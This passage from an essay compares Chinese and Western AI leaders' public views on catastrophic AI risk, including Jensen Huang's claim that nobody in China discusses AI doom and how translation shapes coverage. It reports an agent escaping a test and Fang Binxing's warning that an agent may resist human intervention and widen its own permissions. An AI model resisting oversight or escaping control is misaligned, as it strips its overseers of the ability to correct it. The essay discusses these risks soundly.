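The vocabulary has since changed. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI in September 2026. Tang Jie announced Zhipu's small self-improvement loop the same month. By November Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", as quoted in English by jacquesthibs. If the same fear had been there all along, expressed in different words, we would expect to hear more of it now. Tang has spoken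 about the danger, but "a very plain idea" makes the process sound routine.

### Sincere disagreement

If leaders sincerely think the risk is small, we would expect them to keep saying so to different audiences, and people with nothing to sell to agree with some of them. There is some evidence of this. Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, which works on catastrophic risk, and he has no obvious reason to play it down. On *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the Chinese AI community was less interested in AGI timelines and an intelligence explosion than in useful applications. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans fit every incident and breakthrough into a story about how close AGI is. He thought China's political leaders looked at new evidence without assuming that AGI is close.

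Sheehan's point helps explain how two equally informed people can read about the same escaped agent and disagree about whether the escape was an early stage of something much worse or the result of a badly isolated test.

An essay by a commentator for the Chinese outlet Guancha, reprinted in 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋在All-In峰会上反驳AI末日论* (2026), offers a cultural explanation. It argues that Western fears come from stories such as Prometheus and Frankenstein, in which people are punished for their inventions, while Chinese legends treat technology as a practical matter, as when Suiren makes fire and Yu the Great tames the floods. This explanation doesn't fit Mensch, a Westerner who dismissed extreme risks as science fiction, or Zhang Hongjiang and Andrew Yao, who are Chinese and take them seriously.

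Circumstances can also shape sincere beliefs, so an opinion can be both sincere and convenient. Qian concluded that China's chip shortage, its government's preference for practical uses and real conviction had probably developed together. A founder who can't buy enough chips may sincerely come to believe that chips matter less than robots. Qian applied the same reasoning to Americans, who have plenty of chips and expect computing power to decide everything.

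### Does nobody in China talk about AI doom?

At the All-In Summit, Huang also claimed that nobody in China talks about AI doom or the end of the world, and that the Chinese are much more realistic. IT之家 reported this in Chinese from an English article in *Business Insider*. Taken literally, the claim was false when he made it:

- In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on how AGI might improve itself until it far surpassed people, as Carnegie Endowment (2024) recounted.
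- In March 2024 Chinese scientists signed the Beijing declaration on red lines, and Zhang Peng appears to have signed it too.
- In early 2026 Chinese articles about Amodei's January essay probably had more than a million readers, AI Frontiers estimated. One user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.
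- In its July article, *Qiushi*'s website cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely. It also gave the opposite view, and concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk.
- On 10 September the *Global Times* reported the fear of three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. David Cowhig's translation blog has the article in English.
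- On 14 September, the day Huang spoke, the standards committee TC260 warned that AI's development might exceed human control.

Two of these items are mainly about what Westerners think, so Huang could reply that the Chinese press was only passing on foreign fears. That reply doesn't work for Gao's paper or TC260's framework.

Later statements weaken the claim. On 20 November Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference on large models that an AI agent needs no consciousness to be dangerous. An agent that gives its goal more weight than its constraints, he said, can treat human intervention as an obstacle and resist it. His four rules, reported in Chinese by Guangming Online, would let AI plan, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but not rewrite its final goals, approve its own evolution, keep expanding its supply of resources by itself or widen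 its own permissions. The same month *Qiushi* warned that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that people did not expect, and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, though the journal did not call for a slowdown.

Huang is closer to the truth if he meant the heads of big Chinese AI companies. Zhou Hongyi and Tang have spoken about losing control of AI, but none of the company heads in the earlier chapters has predicted that it will soon wipe people out.

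Huang put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). He called estimates of 10 percent made up, and recalled Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Ten years later there were more jobs for radiologists than ever. That is a fair reason to distrust precise forecasts about AI, including Huang's forecast of zero.

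### Interviews, translations and headlines

Some of the difference may come from how much leaders say in public and how much of it reaches English readers. Suppose two founders are equally afraid of extinction, and each has a 10 percent chance of mentioning it in any given interview. If the first gives 50 interviews, the chance that he never mentions it is about half of 1 percent. If the second gives only two long interviews, as Liang Wenfeng did, the chance is 81 percent, and a reader who saw no mention of it would conclude that only the first founder was worried.

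Translators and editors then choose what to pass on. ChinaTalk translated only about half of the AGI-Next meeting. Stan noted that the *New York Post*'s version of Xu's answer had him saying that Chinese researchers must go faster so that they can see the dangers, which is a strange reading of what he said. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, three scientists who have been among the most outspoken in China on safety but have had less Western coverage than some others. Someone who read only the headline of The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) might have guessed that there were none.

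Dramatic remarks from the US spread most widely. Jacob Coxon's post on resigning from Anthropic had about 90 million views within a day and later 170 million, according to 虎嗅网. Liu Shengyu's essay about the "cruel arms race" at DeepSeek passed 100,000 views in two days. The comparison is rough because WeChat's public counter stops at 100,000, but few people outside China can have read Liu's essay in full.

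Press coverage probably exaggerates the difference from US leaders, more for China than for Europe, but it can't explain all of it. Mensch gives interviews in English and French, and reporters have repeatedly asked him about extreme risks, yet he still rejects the American warnings. Leaders could also sign the 2023 statement on extinction without being interviewed, but Robin Li, Pony Ma and Ren Zhengfei do not seem to have signed it.
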